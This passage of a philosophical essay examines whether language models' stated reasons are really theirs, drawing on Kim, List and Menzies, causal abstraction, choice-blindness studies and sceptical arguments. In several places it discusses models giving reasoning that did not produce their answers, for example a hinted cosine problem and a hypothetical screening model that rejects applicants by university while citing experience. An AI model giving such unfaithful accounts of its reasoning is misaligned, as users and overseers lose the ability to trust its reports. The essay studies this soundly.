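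The argument is easy to apply to a language model because we can inspect the lower-level cause. In the question about Ralph and his iPhone at Iwo Jima, let $N$ be the exact pattern of activations, let $M$ be the model's treating the battle as earlier than the iPhone, and let $B$ be the answer that the sentence contains an anachronism. $M$ supervenes on $N$, which means that $M$ cannot change without a change in the activations. If $N$ is enough to produce $B$, then by Kim's principle $M$ does not cause $B$.

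Used in this way, the argument proves more than critics of models' explanations can accept. It would apply equally to the juror whom the fingerprint match convinced, because her neurons were enough to produce her vote. The undermining argument depends on a contrast between reasons that helped to produce an answer and reasons that didn't, but the exclusion principle would imply that no reason ever helps. Kim himself concluded that mental properties can cause things only if they are reducible to physical ones, not that thoughts do nothing.

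Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit replied with what they called program explanation. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks as the water in it comes to the boil. A particular molecule may have struck the glass hard enough to start the crack. The water's temperature ensured that some molecule or other would have enough energy to do this, although the temperature did not itself strike the glass. Similarly, a computer program ensures that a result appears, although the circuits do all the physical work. On this account, the fact that the model treats the battle as earlier than the iPhone ensures that its activations will be of some kind that leads to the right answer.

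On Jackson and Pettit's account, a reason can explain an answer, but only the lower level produces it. A strict defender of step 3 of the undermining argument could therefore object that the reason still did not help produce the answer.

### Making a difference

Difference-making accounts go further and count the reason as a cause. List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, set two conditions for $M$ to cause $B$:

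$$M \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg M \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg B$$

The arrow means that if the first thing were true, the second would be too. $B$ must be present in all the situations with $M$ that are most similar to the actual one, and absent in all the most similar situations without $M$.

Their simplest illustration comes from Stephen Yablo. A pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson is enough to cause the peck, but it fails the second condition. Without that exact shade, the target would most likely have been scarlet or another red, and the pigeon would still have pecked. The target's being red meets both conditions.

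James Woodward made a similar point, that a monkey's reach depends on its intention and not on the exact sequence of neural firing. He used an experiment in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in a part of the brain that encodes plans to reach for things. From the average firing rates, a computer program predicted with 67.5 per cent accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If one sequence had not occurred, another that encoded the same intention could have taken its place, and the monkey would have reached for the same target.

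List and Menzies call such a relation realization-insensitive because it survives small changes in how the higher-level cause is realized. They prove that in these cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, the reverse of what Kim's argument implies. But the result depends on the system. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson, the exact shade, rather than redness, would cause it to peck.

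Kim had a stronger notion of causation in mind, on which a cause generates its effect and does not merely make a difference to it. List and Menzies reply that nobody has made this notion clear. If it means only that the cause reliably guarantees the effect, it counts too many things as causes. A man who takes a contraceptive pill is guaranteed not to get pregnant, but the pill isn't the cause. Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to their account, develops an alternative from Yablo's earlier work, and doubts their claim that the exclusion principle is false when applied to difference-making. The technical dispute remains open, but difference-making is the notion that matters for using stated reasons to make predictions.

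### An answer that depends on the reason

Suppose a model answers that the sentence about Ralph and his iPhone contains an anachronism. If researchers change Ralph's name to Tom, the pattern of activations changes slightly, so $N$ is gone, but the model still treats the battle as earlier than the phone and gives the same answer. If they instead replace the iPhone with a field radio, $M$ is gone too, and the model answers that there is no anachronism. Moving Ralph and his iPhone to a battle fought in 2016 has the same effect.

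If the model responds this way to many such changes, $M$ meets both conditions. $N$ fails the second because the answer stays the same without $N$. The answer depends on the order of the dates, not on the exact pattern of activations, even though that pattern was enough to produce it.

The same conditions can show how general the reason is. List and Menzies imagine a drug that cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more. If a patient takes exactly 150 and recovers, taking at least 150 made the difference, because 200 would also have worked. By the same standard, the model's answer depended on the battle taking place before there were iPhones, not on its taking place in 1945 rather than 1944. A model that cited only the year would be giving a slightly more specific reason than the one its answer depended on, although most readers would infer the more general one.

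In a real model, changing Ralph's name might sometimes reverse the answer, and then the order of the dates would not be enough to explain it. Chance also complicates the test. List and Menzies discuss only causes that work without exception, but Cox and colleagues had their models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt could lead to different answers. For a language model, the practical question is how much the order of the dates changes the probability of the answer.

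### Finding the reason inside the network

Changing the prompt shows what an answer depends on, but not how the network represents that information. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is something inside the network, such as a direction in its activations, and the content is what the vehicle represents, such as the date of a battle. Confusing the two makes the date look like a second item in the network that competes with the activations to cause the answer. On the levels view, the activations affect the answer as they do partly because they represent that date.

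Researchers can test this with causal abstraction, a framework that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed. They begin with a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task. They also need a rule, $\tau$, that translates the network's states into values of the simple model's variables. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one changes the network and then translates the result, or translates the change first and makes it in the simple model:

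$$\tau\big(\text{network after setting } n\big) = \text{simple model after setting } \tau(n)$$

Here $n$ is a state of some part of the network. In practice, researchers can run the network on two prompts, copy that part's activations from one run into the other, and compare the new answer with the one the simple model predicts.

For the question about Ralph, the simple model might have one variable for the date of the battle and another for the date of the device, and return "anachronism" when the second date is later. A rival model might return "anachronism" whenever the question is about an old war, as in the case where the date led to the answer by a deviant route. The table gives each model's prediction when researchers replace the activations that seem to carry the date of the battle.

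| Question | Activations copied from a question about | Comparing dates predicts | The old-war rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone at Iwo Jima | a battle in 2016 | no anachronism | no anachronism |
| iPhone at a battle in 2016 | Iwo Jima | anachronism | anachronism |
| Field radio at a battle in 2016 | Iwo Jima | no anachronism | anachronism |

Only the field radio distinguishes the two. The Texas and California experiment similarly tested whether a particular part of the network carried the state that the answer depended on.

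Causal abstraction makes the claim that a mechanism realises a reason precise enough to test. But the result depends on the rule for translating between the network and the simple model. A complicated enough rule can do the comparing itself, so a simple model may seem to fit a network that works quite differently. A powerful probe raises the same worry. A simple model that fits the network on questions about battles may also fail to fit it on questions about paintings.

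### Where explanations do compete

Not everyone who studies these mechanisms would leave room for reasons at another level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a model's internal mechanisms contain the reason it makes a prediction. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's intermediate activations. Williams and colleagues in effect reply that no single level has a unique claim to be the mechanism, and that the best level depends on what researchers want to know. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are describing a reason why, which need not exclude an agent's reason. Their standard is still a good one for any text offered as a description of the model's steps.

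*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) takes three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the method it uses, and the parts that carry out the method. When Claude adds 36 and 59, the problem is to find their sum, and the parts are its weights and activations. An account of the activations does not compete with an account of the method. But Claude describes carrying the 1, which is a different method from the one Anthropic found, so appealing to a higher level does not make its description accurate.

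Considerations compete with each other in the same way. Suppose the field radio experiment had favoured the old-war rule. The model's answer would still depend on a consideration, that the question concerned an old war, and the replies to Kim would defend that consideration against the objection that the activations alone produced the answer. But the replies would not support the claim that the model relied on the order of the dates, which is the reason it wrote down. Similarly, a bank whose lending model responds to postcodes can't defend a letter about the applicant's income by saying that reasons and activations belong to different levels, because postcode and income belong to the same level.

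## The view that a reason becomes one's own by being upheld

The views discussed so far judge a stated reason by what the answer depended on when the speaker gave it. Other philosophers also look at what the speaker does next. On their view, giving a reason is more a commitment to treat a consideration as relevant from now on than a report on the past. If a manager explains that she turned down an applicant for lack of experience, her colleagues will expect her to apply the same standard to the next applicant, and they can complain if she doesn't. If she keeps applying it, lack of experience becomes one of her reasons for turning people down, even if she really rejected the first applicant because of an accent.

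This view challenges step 3 of the undermining argument, the claim that a reason is an agent's own only if it helped to produce what it explains. The view's defenders disagree about what upholding a reason involves, so some versions challenge the claim more seriously than others.

### Five accounts

Richard Moran argues in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that people usually know what they believe because they make up their own minds. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you consider the clouds rather than your mental states. Moran contrasts this with a patient whose therapist uses evidence about her behaviour to convince her that she believes someone has betrayed her. When she considers whether the person did betray her, she can't say that they did. She can attribute the belief to herself, as an observer might, but she doesn't endorse it.

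Applied to reasons, this suggests that people can answer "Why do you think so?" by deciding what supports the belief. But the decision has to take effect. The juror who was swayed by the defendant's accent could sincerely decide that the fingerprint is what supports a conviction and still be swayed by the next defendant's accent.

In "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007) and other papers, Victoria McGeer gives more weight to what people do after they have described themselves. Children learn to match their actions to their words as well as their words to their actions, and other people criticise them when the two don't match. Someone who says she values punctuality therefore has a reason to start arriving on time. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, draws on McGeer's idea that such statements have forward-looking truth conditions, so later conduct can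 make them more accurate.

J. David Velleman's account also covers reasons people give before they act. His *Practical Reflection* (1989) begins with someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly can't think why, and stops to work it out. Velleman thinks people want to understand what they are doing, and that this gives them a motive to do what fits their understanding of themselves. Once you have told a friend you are going to the library to return a book, going there makes more sense to you than wandering to the park. The stated reason then helps produce the action, so step 3 is satisfied.

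Derek Strijbos and Leon de Bruin apply similar ideas to confabulation in "Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping" (2015). They accept that people may work out their own reasons by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others, and may get those reasons wrong. But a person who misinterprets herself can change her own thinking and behaviour until the interpretation fits, a remedy she doesn't have when she misinterprets a neighbour. On this account, choice-blindness experiments show a gap between what people chose and what they say they chose, but not whether people can close it afterwards.

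As Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Robert Brandom holds that anyone who asserts something commits herself to it and to what follows from it, and that others can challenge whether she is entitled to it. She may be committed to more than she realises, because what follows depends on what else she accepts. For example, a red berry is probably ripe if it's a raspberry and unripe if it's a blackberry. When two of her commitments conflict, she ought to withdraw or revise one. If she ignores the conflict, she is still committed to both, and others are entitled to object. For McGeer, by contrast, someone who never lived up to a description of herself would have described herself wrongly.

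### Useful fictions

None of these accounts explains why people come to believe reasons they made up. Cushman (2020) proposes in *Rationalization is rational* that doing so is useful. Cushman defines rationalization as inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made a past action rational, and then often adopting them.

Rationalizing an error can leave you with a false belief. Suppose you want a cookie and believe the cookies are in the kitchen, but you walk into the living room. If you infer that you never wanted one, or that the cookies are in the living room, you now believe something false. Cushman agrees that rationalization would do harm if every action came from either sound reasoning or error. But instincts, habits and social norms also guide what people do, and they often contain information that a person has never put into words.

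In one of Cushman's examples, an infant crawls to a high place and pulls back from the edge by instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If the infant then treats the movement as though it had come from that belief, and adopts the belief, the infant now holds something true that can guide later decisions. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. It is a fiction because no belief, hidden or otherwise, caused the movement.

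Something similar might happen in a language model. The model can answer quickly by drawing on patterns in its training data, then write down a general principle that fits the answer and apply that principle to the next question. The principle may be useful even if it did not help produce the first answer.

The weak point in Cushman's theory is the claim that rationalization is beneficial on average. If an official's habits are prejudiced, the beliefs that would make those habits rational are prejudiced too, and adopting them makes matters worse. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions*, a 2020 commentary on Cushman's article, objects more generally that rationalization is unlikely to be adaptive in many important areas. Stafford's *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* questions the strength of the evidence for rationalization.

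In one experiment Cushman describes, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. People who believed they had picked Greece came to like Greece more. Since they had not made a choice, there was no information to extract from it. Cushman can reply that a generally useful process will sometimes misfire, but then the experiment supports only the claim that people adopt such preferences, not that they gain by doing so.

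### What people do after defending a choice they didn't make

Choice-blindness experiments test more directly whether people later act on reasons they have made up, since the experimenter knows that the reasons did not produce the original choice. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) repeated their card trick with 40 people, who chose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs. Participants explained six of their choices, and for three of these the experimenter had handed them the face they had rejected. They then rated both faces in each of the six pairs and chose from all 15 pairs again, this time without any tricks.

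People chose the same face the second time in 93.3 per cent of cases without a swap and 56.6 per cent of cases with one. For swaps they had not noticed, the figure was 43.8 per cent, so in more than half of those cases they chose the face they had originally turned down. The 56.6 per cent figure is safer to rely on, because people may be less likely to notice a swap when their preference was slight. At the end of the experiment, people rated their original choice above the rejected face by an average of 1.2 points on a ten-point scale without a swap and 0.2 points after one. The experience had mostly erased the preference, and reversed it only in some cases.

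People had also looked longer at the face they were explaining, and familiarity alone can make a face more attractive. To check this, Johansson and colleagues showed another group the rejected face for ten seconds without pretending that these people had chosen it. This group stuck to its original choices 78.3 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent for people who had explained a swapped choice, so familiarity can't account for the whole effect. But everyone in the swapped condition both believed they had chosen the face and gave reasons for choosing it, so Johansson and colleagues could not tell which of these changed their preferences.

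A later study, *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), separated the effect of explaining an answer from the effect of only acknowledging it. People in Sweden marked on a scale how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools to the state. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only had to read out each answer and say what it meant, while the other half also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone who thought an answer was wrong could change it.

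The first experiment had 140 participants and the second had 232. In each, participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. They rated the same proposals on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. The table gives the share of ratings that had moved to the opposite side of the scale from the person's original answer.

| Experiment | Answers | Minutes later | A week later |
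|---|---|---|---|
| First | Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% |
| First | Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% |
| First | Not altered | 11% | 12% |
| Second | Altered and accepted | 67% | 47% |
| Second | Altered and corrected | 6% | 8% |
| Second | Not altered | 13% | 17% |

Combining the experiments, Strandberg and colleagues estimated that accepting an altered answer moved people about 17 points further on the 100-point scale than correcting it did, when measured a few minutes later. They estimated that explaining the accepted answer added about 10 more points.

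This is the best evidence here that giving reasons for an answer commits people to it. However, the researchers randomly assigned who would explain their answers but not who would accept the altered ones, and people who had to explain corrected somewhat more of them. The accepted answers in the two groups may therefore have differed from the start. Across all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining made a difference of only about 3 points in each experiment, which was not statistically significant. People who talked longer about an accepted answer did not change their views more either.

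Other experiments found smaller or shorter-lived changes. Strandberg and colleagues mention an earlier study in which preferences for faces shifted soon after the trick but had reverted by a later test. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville tested 100 people, who detected at most 37.2 per cent of the swaps. When people missed a swap, only 20 per cent of their responses implied a significant change of preference, and 62 per cent stayed with the original preference. People often go on to act in line with a reason they have made up, but they may also give it for one choice and never use it again.

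### Whether explanations of AI decisions can do the same

Peters uses the study by Strandberg and colleagues to answer the argument that people are just as opaque as AI systems. Even if a person's explanation is false when she gives it, she tends to make it truer by acting on it, and other people's criticism helps keep her to it. Peters argues that AI systems have no such connection to their explanations.

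Peters has in mind systems in which a complex model makes decisions and a separate program explains them. The program might change one detail of a case at a time, record how the decision changes, and list the details that seem to matter most. It has no effect on the model. Suppose the model predicts who will reoffend, and the explanation cites a man's age when the model relied on his ethnicity. Because the two are correlated in the records, the explanation may predict some decisions correctly. But it will remain false until a programmer corrects it, whereas a human official who cited age could start deciding by age. Peters also warns that people may trust these explanations too much, because they are used to explanations from people who will try to live up to them.

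Peters also defends human explanations with a weaker argument, that if people often failed to act on the reasons they gave, others would constantly accuse them of inconsistency, which doesn't happen. But inconsistency is easy to miss. Participants in the Swedish experiments failed to notice about half of the reversals of political opinions they had stated only minutes earlier, and a manager's colleagues rarely see all of her decisions side by side. Still, Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than automated ones, which doesn't depend on people usually being consistent.

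A chatbot doesn't fit Peters's description. The same network produces the answer and the explanation, and the explanation becomes part of the text it processes when writing its next answer. Suppose a user asks a model to screen job applications one at a time. The model rejects the first because of the applicant's university but says the applicant lacked experience. That explanation is still in the conversation when the model reads the second application, and it may lead the model to judge that applicant by experience. If so, the explanation has regulated a later decision, and Peters's argument fails for that conversation.

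But it may still hold for the next conversation. A new conversation normally starts without the earlier text, and nothing the model wrote has changed its weights. Another manager who uses the same model may therefore get decisions that are again based on universities but explained by experience. A system that saves notes between conversations could avoid this if it retrieves the right note and the note affects the decision.

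Training can have a more permanent effect. Developers often train models on reasoning that models have written, usually by favouring text that led to a good answer. This could teach a model to rely on the considerations it cites. It could also teach the model to write more convincing reasons while deciding as before, because an answer can be right whether or not the stated reasons produced it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training on reasons makes them regulate decisions, and the answer may differ between training methods.

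### Evidence from models

A good experiment would follow the design used with people. Researchers would have a model state a reason or principle, then give it new choices in which that reason favoured one option and the model's usual behaviour favoured the other. They would present some choices in the same conversation and others in a new one. The available evidence is less direct.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, tested whether giving a reason first affects a choice. Three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters answered survey questions about affordable housing in the role of a described person, such as a Republican who rents. They either chose an answer directly or wrote a brief explanation first. The answers differed in 20.6 to 35.3 per cent of the comparisons, depending on the model. Some of this difference would have appeared anyway,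 because the models generated each reply independently and with some randomness. The models were also speaking for an invented person, so their explanations didn't state the models' own principles.

Cai and colleagues also found that the order of the questions mattered. They measured how much more support fell among homeowners than among renters when a housing project moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the gap was 0.242 points on a four-point scale, close to the 0.285 they found in people. But changing which project came first in the questions shifted the model's result by 0.367 points, more than the gap itself. A model's answers can depend heavily on how the questions are arranged, even when nobody has asked it for reasons. An experiment on stated principles would need to rule out this influence.

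Muhammad examined a single conversation with Claude Sonnet in November 2025. Asked whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, the model opposed a ban and favoured regulation, partly because the products could comfort lonely people. Muhammad then asked it to reconsider the question in terms such as "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model called for stronger regulation but still opposed a ban, arguing that we regulate social media without banning it.

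Next, Muhammad asked the model to suppose long-term studies had found that AI companions made people more withdrawn and damaged their mental health. The model acknowledged that this conflicted with what it had said about comfort, and that a ban would be easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread. But it never withdrew the earlier claim outright. Muhammad concludes that the model was better at describing how someone should revise their commitments than at revising its own.

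This seems a little harsh. The studies were hypothetical, so a conditional conclusion was reasonable, and a careful person might have answered the same way. Muhammad concedes that the test was narrow and the standard strict. The conversation does show that a model can keep to a conclusion under pressure and connect a new fact to the claim it casts doubt on, but not what the model would do if it had to act on its policy, or what it would have told another user.

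In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic expects Claude both to uphold its reasons and to report them accurately. Claude's reasoning before an answer may be exploratory, but it should be continuous with the answer and reflect the reasoning that actually underlies Claude's behaviour. A model that always answered as its text suggests would meet the continuity requirement, but it would fail the other if a user's hint had determined both the text and the answer, as in the hinted cosine problem. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will examine the values in the document and endorse them as its own, which is closer to what Moran means by making up one's mind.

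### A reason adopted too late

An obvious objection is that nobody can change the cause of an act by adopting a reason afterwards. Suppose an official refuses a man parole because of his ethnicity, says it was because of his age, and from then on does decide by age. Her explanation accurately describes her later decisions, but it was false about the first man, and he has a right to a new hearing. A view that counted age as her reason for refusing him would excuse what she did.

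Defenders can accept this. Peters says that a commitment can't alter the cause of a past decision, and Cushman calls the invented reasons fictions. Defenders can add that people often ask for reasons to learn what someone stands by. A new colleague who asks the official how she decides parole cases wants to know how she will decide them next week, and "by age" is now a true answer.

Moran has a better reply about beliefs. Unlike a refusal, a belief lasts, and "Why do you believe that?" is about the present. Someone who first believed a rumour because a friend told her can truthfully cite the company's accounts that sustain her belief now. Followers of Davidson who count sustaining reasons can agree. The two sides then disagree only about completed acts and answers, and there the objection succeeds.

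The objection also doesn't apply to reasoning that helps keep a model's early answer in place until the model gives it. Velleman's account allows for the same thing in people, who may act partly because of how they have just described themselves. But if the model would have given the same answer anyway, from the same cause, writing a reason beside it does not uphold that reason.

The view therefore still requires evidence about causes, but it changes which effects count. Davidson's followers look for a consideration's effect on the original answer, while McGeer and Peters look for its effect on later ones. If a stated reason has neither effect, only Brandom could still treat it as the speaker's own, because on his account a person is bound by what she says even if she ignores it.

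### Consistency that comes from the text

An objection to this view is that a model may keep to its stated reason only because the words are already in the conversation, in which case no agent is upholding anything. If a screening conversation begins with a remark about experience, later remarks about experience are a natural continuation, whoever wrote the first one.

Researchers could compare how a reason affects a model's later decisions when the model wrote it, when the same words appear in a user's message, and when researchers inserted it into the model's earlier reply. If the effect were the same in every case, the model would be responding to the words and not to having given the reason. In experiments by Cox and colleagues, models often followed doctored reasoning that replaced their own, which suggests that inserted reasons can strongly influence what a model does.

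But people fail this comparison too. Participants in the Swedish experiments defended opinions that a tablet had falsely shown as theirs, and many still held them a week later. People also rely on notes, contracts and reminders from friends to keep to what they have said, and McGeer thinks that this kind of social pressure is how people learn to regulate themselves at all. If a commitment can be someone's own when a friend has to remind her of it, a model's need to have the text in front of it doesn't show that its reason isn't its own.

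A better test of whether someone upholds a reason or only repeats it is what they do when keeping to it would be a mistake. Participants in the Swedish experiments rejected about half of the altered answers, and were more likely to do so when they had been confident of their original view. A model that upheld its reasons should object to an inserted reason that conflicts with its other views. It should also apply its own reasons to cases the conversation hasn't mentioned, and drop them when given a good argument against them. If it follows whatever reason appears last, or keeps using one after admitting that it was wrong, its consistency comes from the text of the conversation.

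Even a model that passed these tests might uphold its reasons only until the conversation ended. If it promised a user that it would judge applicants by experience, the user could hold it to that for the rest of the conversation, but an applicant it assessed in a new conversation the next day would have no such assurance. People also forget what they have said and contradict themselves, but in the Swedish experiments a good part of the change remained a week later.

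## The view that there is no agent whose reasons could be undermined

Some writers think that a language model isn't the kind of thing that has reasons, so no behaviour could make its stated reasons its own, even keeping to them for a whole conversation. On their view, the conclusion of the undermining argument is true, but the experiments are irrelevant to it, because a probe that reads an answer early can't undermine reasons the model never had.

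### Text that nobody stands behind

Keshet (2026) defends this view in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* as part of an argument about moral responsibility. Keshet thinks that only something that can commit itself to what it does can be responsible, and that to do this it must have thoughts that mean something to it, which philosophers call intrinsic intentionality, and be able to regard its actions as its own. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is faulty rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks a model's text is like the thermometer's reading.

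The software draws each token at random from the probabilities the network computes, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Keshet argues that a random draw is not a decision, though it may look like one, because nothing weighs the options or stands by the result. Keshet makes the same argument about reasoning models. A system may write several lines of reasoning and keep the answer that most of them reach, but counting answers does not involve weighing the reasons for them.

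The point about sampling is correct, but it does little to support the argument. If the network gives "anachronism" a probability of 99 per cent, the random draw hardly affects the answer, and we still want to know why the probability is so high. Developers can also turn the randomness off, and Keshet presumably wouldn't say that the model had then begun to choose. The argument depends instead on the claim that nothing means anything to the model. If that is true, a model can't treat the date of a battle as a reason for an answer.

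Keshet supports this claim partly by saying that training teaches a model to predict human text, never uses text the model has sampled, and connects words only to other words. This description fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which developers score the model's own outputs. People also learn some facts from text, such as the date of the battle of Iwo Jima. Keshet could answer that people have connected many other words to things they have seen and done. That difference is real, but philosophers disagree about whether meaning requires such connections.

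Having reasons also seems to require less than being responsible. A two-year-old who reaches for a cup because she is thirsty has a reason for reaching, though nobody would blame her for spilling it. Only one of Keshet's two requirements, the one about meaning, clearly applies to reasons.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues from how developers build chatbots rather than from whether chatbots are conscious. For Sarma, an agent must treat some boundaries as non-negotiable and be able to stop before crossing one, even if continuing promises a better result. An autopilot whose instruments contradict each other goes on calculating the best course from their readings, whereas a human pilot sees that she must not continue. Developers usually train chatbots with a second model that gives each reply a single score, based on human ratings. If accuracy is worth 100 points, Sarma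 argues, the system will give it up for 101 points' worth of pleasing the user. Sarma concludes that such a system can imitate respect for a norm but can't have it, however much developers refine the training.

Sarma concludes that a model's stated reasoning only justifies its conclusion and does not constrain it, because the same process writes both and training rewards them together. This is false as a general claim. Doctored reasoning often changed models' answers, and Qwen3-4B did far worse at mathematics without its reasoning. Rewarding correct answers can favour reasoning that does constrain them.

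Sarma also infers too much about how a model works in use from how it was trained. Training adjusts the weights to raise a score, but the finished network computes probabilities, not scores, when it writes. Whether it treats anything as non-negotiable depends on what the training produced. Natural selection shaped human beings by a single measure, reproductive success, yet Sarma accepts that people can respect norms. And even if models can't respect norms, they might still have reasons. For example, a juror who would have changed her vote for a large enough bribe may still have voted to convict because of fingerprint evidence.

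### Text that drives the answer

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) ask what reasoning text is if it is not an account of thinking. They answer that it stores the state of a computation, and they make no claim about agency. The situation is like solving a problem on a whiteboard when you lose your memory every ten seconds and can only read the board and add one word in each interval. You would write whatever helped you continue, perhaps in private shorthand, and much of your thinking would never reach the board.

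A model is in a similar position. If $S_k$ is the text so far and $\mathcal{M}$ is the network together with the random draw, then

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end. Attention does reach back to activations at earlier positions, but the network could recompute those from the text, so they carry no extra information. An early answer that a probe can read at the end of the prompt is therefore something the network could work out again from the question at any later step.

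Levy and colleagues give the example of the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones. For the sixth,

$$42 = 1 \times 14 + 1 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 + 5 \times 1 + 14 \times 1$$

The program needs the first five numbers to compute 42, but a list of them doesn't show the rule it used. The program would work just as well if it added 10 to every number it wrote down and subtracted 10 whenever it read one back, but a reader who saw "24" would not know that it stood for 14.

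Models may not use such codes very often. Levy and colleagues accept that training on human language may make models tend to use words with their ordinary meanings. The experiments with doctored reasoning support this, since models often switched to the answer that the edited English implied. But on the formal task from Arizona State University, models did as well with irrelevant text as with correct reasoning.

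Suppose a tax program prints each line of a form, uses it to calculate the next, and leaves nothing out. If someone changes a line, the tax due changes too. The printout would meet the strict requirements for faithfulness that Barez and colleagues proposed. Yet few people would say the program had a reason for concluding that you owe £300. The printout gives the reasons why you owe £300, and you may have good reason to accept that figure, but there is no agent whose reasons the printout could express.

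If language models are like the tax program, even reasoning text that fully drives the answer does not express a model's reasons, so faithfulness is not sufficient for having reasons. This is easy to miss because unfaithful reasoning can look like evidence that models don't have reasons. Someone who thinks that models can't have reasons should also deny that DeepSeek-R1 had reasons for its answers to graduate-level science questions, where the text and the internal state advanced together.

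The experiments would still matter for other purposes if there were no agent, because a consideration can affect an output either way. A lender's letter explaining a decision is false if it cites a consideration that did not affect that decision.

### The performer and the character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. We can then speak of its beliefs and goals, as we do with characters in a play, without supposing that the system itself is like a person. They compare the chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, because it maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and refines that range as the conversation continues, instead of committing to one character in advance.

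On this view, a stated reason belongs to the character. A novelist may decide that the butler did it before writing the chapter in which the detective works this out from a footprint. This doesn't show that the detective ignored the footprint, because in the story she reasoned from it. Similarly, an early answer in the network would not show that the character's reason differs from the one it gives. In the hinted cosine problem, the network is like a novelist who adds the footprint after choosing the culprit.

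But defending the stated reasons this way makes them much less useful. In a detective novel, the footprint is a reason to think the butler is guilty only within the story. He is guilty because the novelist chose him. Someone who asks Claude to multiply a cosine by 5 wants an answer that depends on the cosine, not a story about a character who calculated it.

The role-play view doesn't show that all of a model's reasoning is pretence. An actor can play a surgeon without operating on anyone, but an actor who plays a mathematician and improvises correct solutions to new problems has to solve them. Similarly, if the network must compare dates to write lines for a character who compares dates, it has actually compared them, even if the character is fictional.

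### Replies from philosophers of mind

People who deny that models have minds often say that a model is only predicting the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that such an explanation makes talk of beliefs unnecessary only if accepting it means rejecting the explanation in terms of beliefs, and only if it is the better of the two.

They think these tests are harder to pass than people realise. Predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" can involve logic, so a system trained to predict may have learned some logic. The description "it predicts the next token" fits anything a model might write, so we can't use it to predict what the model will do. But "it compares the dates" implies that the model will flag an iPhone at Iwo Jima and not a field radio.

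Other arguments hold that a mind requires something models lack, such as a body. Keshet's demand that words be connected to experience is similar. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such requirements are contested, so a defender of machine minds doesn't have to accept them. The dispute remains unresolved, because theories on which models have beliefs are contested too.

They think that models may have beliefs and desires on one simple account, which treats a belief as an internal state that has a content and the right effects on behaviour. They are more cautious about attributing rational deliberation and moral agency to models. Whether simple beliefs and desires are enough for a model to have reasons depends on what a reason requires. For Davidson, an agent's reason consists of a desire and a belief that cause the action in the right way, so they might be enough. Keshet also requires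 the agent to endorse what it does, and a simple belief doesn't provide that.

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue that language models don't think, because a thinker must be rational and a language model would not be. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reply that a bad inference is still an inference, so an irrational model would still be thinking.

But on the question of reasons, Gottlieb and colleagues end up close to the sceptics. They suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate one thing with another. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it even after learning that the fish had been poisoned. New experiences can weaken the association, but information can't. Gottlieb and colleagues compare training to such experiences, because more text can weaken a link between words and low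 ratings can discourage a response.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that nothing a user tells a model can be the model's reason, even though it can change the model's answer and so look like one. They argue that an agent's reason must be something the agent believes, that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights, and that a conversation doesn't change the weights.

The claim that beliefs must be stored in the weights is the weakest part of this argument. It implies that the date of the battle could be a model's reason for its answer about Ralph, but that his having an iPhone could not, because it appears only in the prompt. Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs, and activations could carry a passing judgement. Researchers changed Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento by changing its activations without changing its weights. Models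 also don't seem to resist new information the way the lutefisk association does. If a user added that Ralph was an actor on a film set, a capable model would probably withdraw its objection to the iPhone.

### A weak standard of responsiveness

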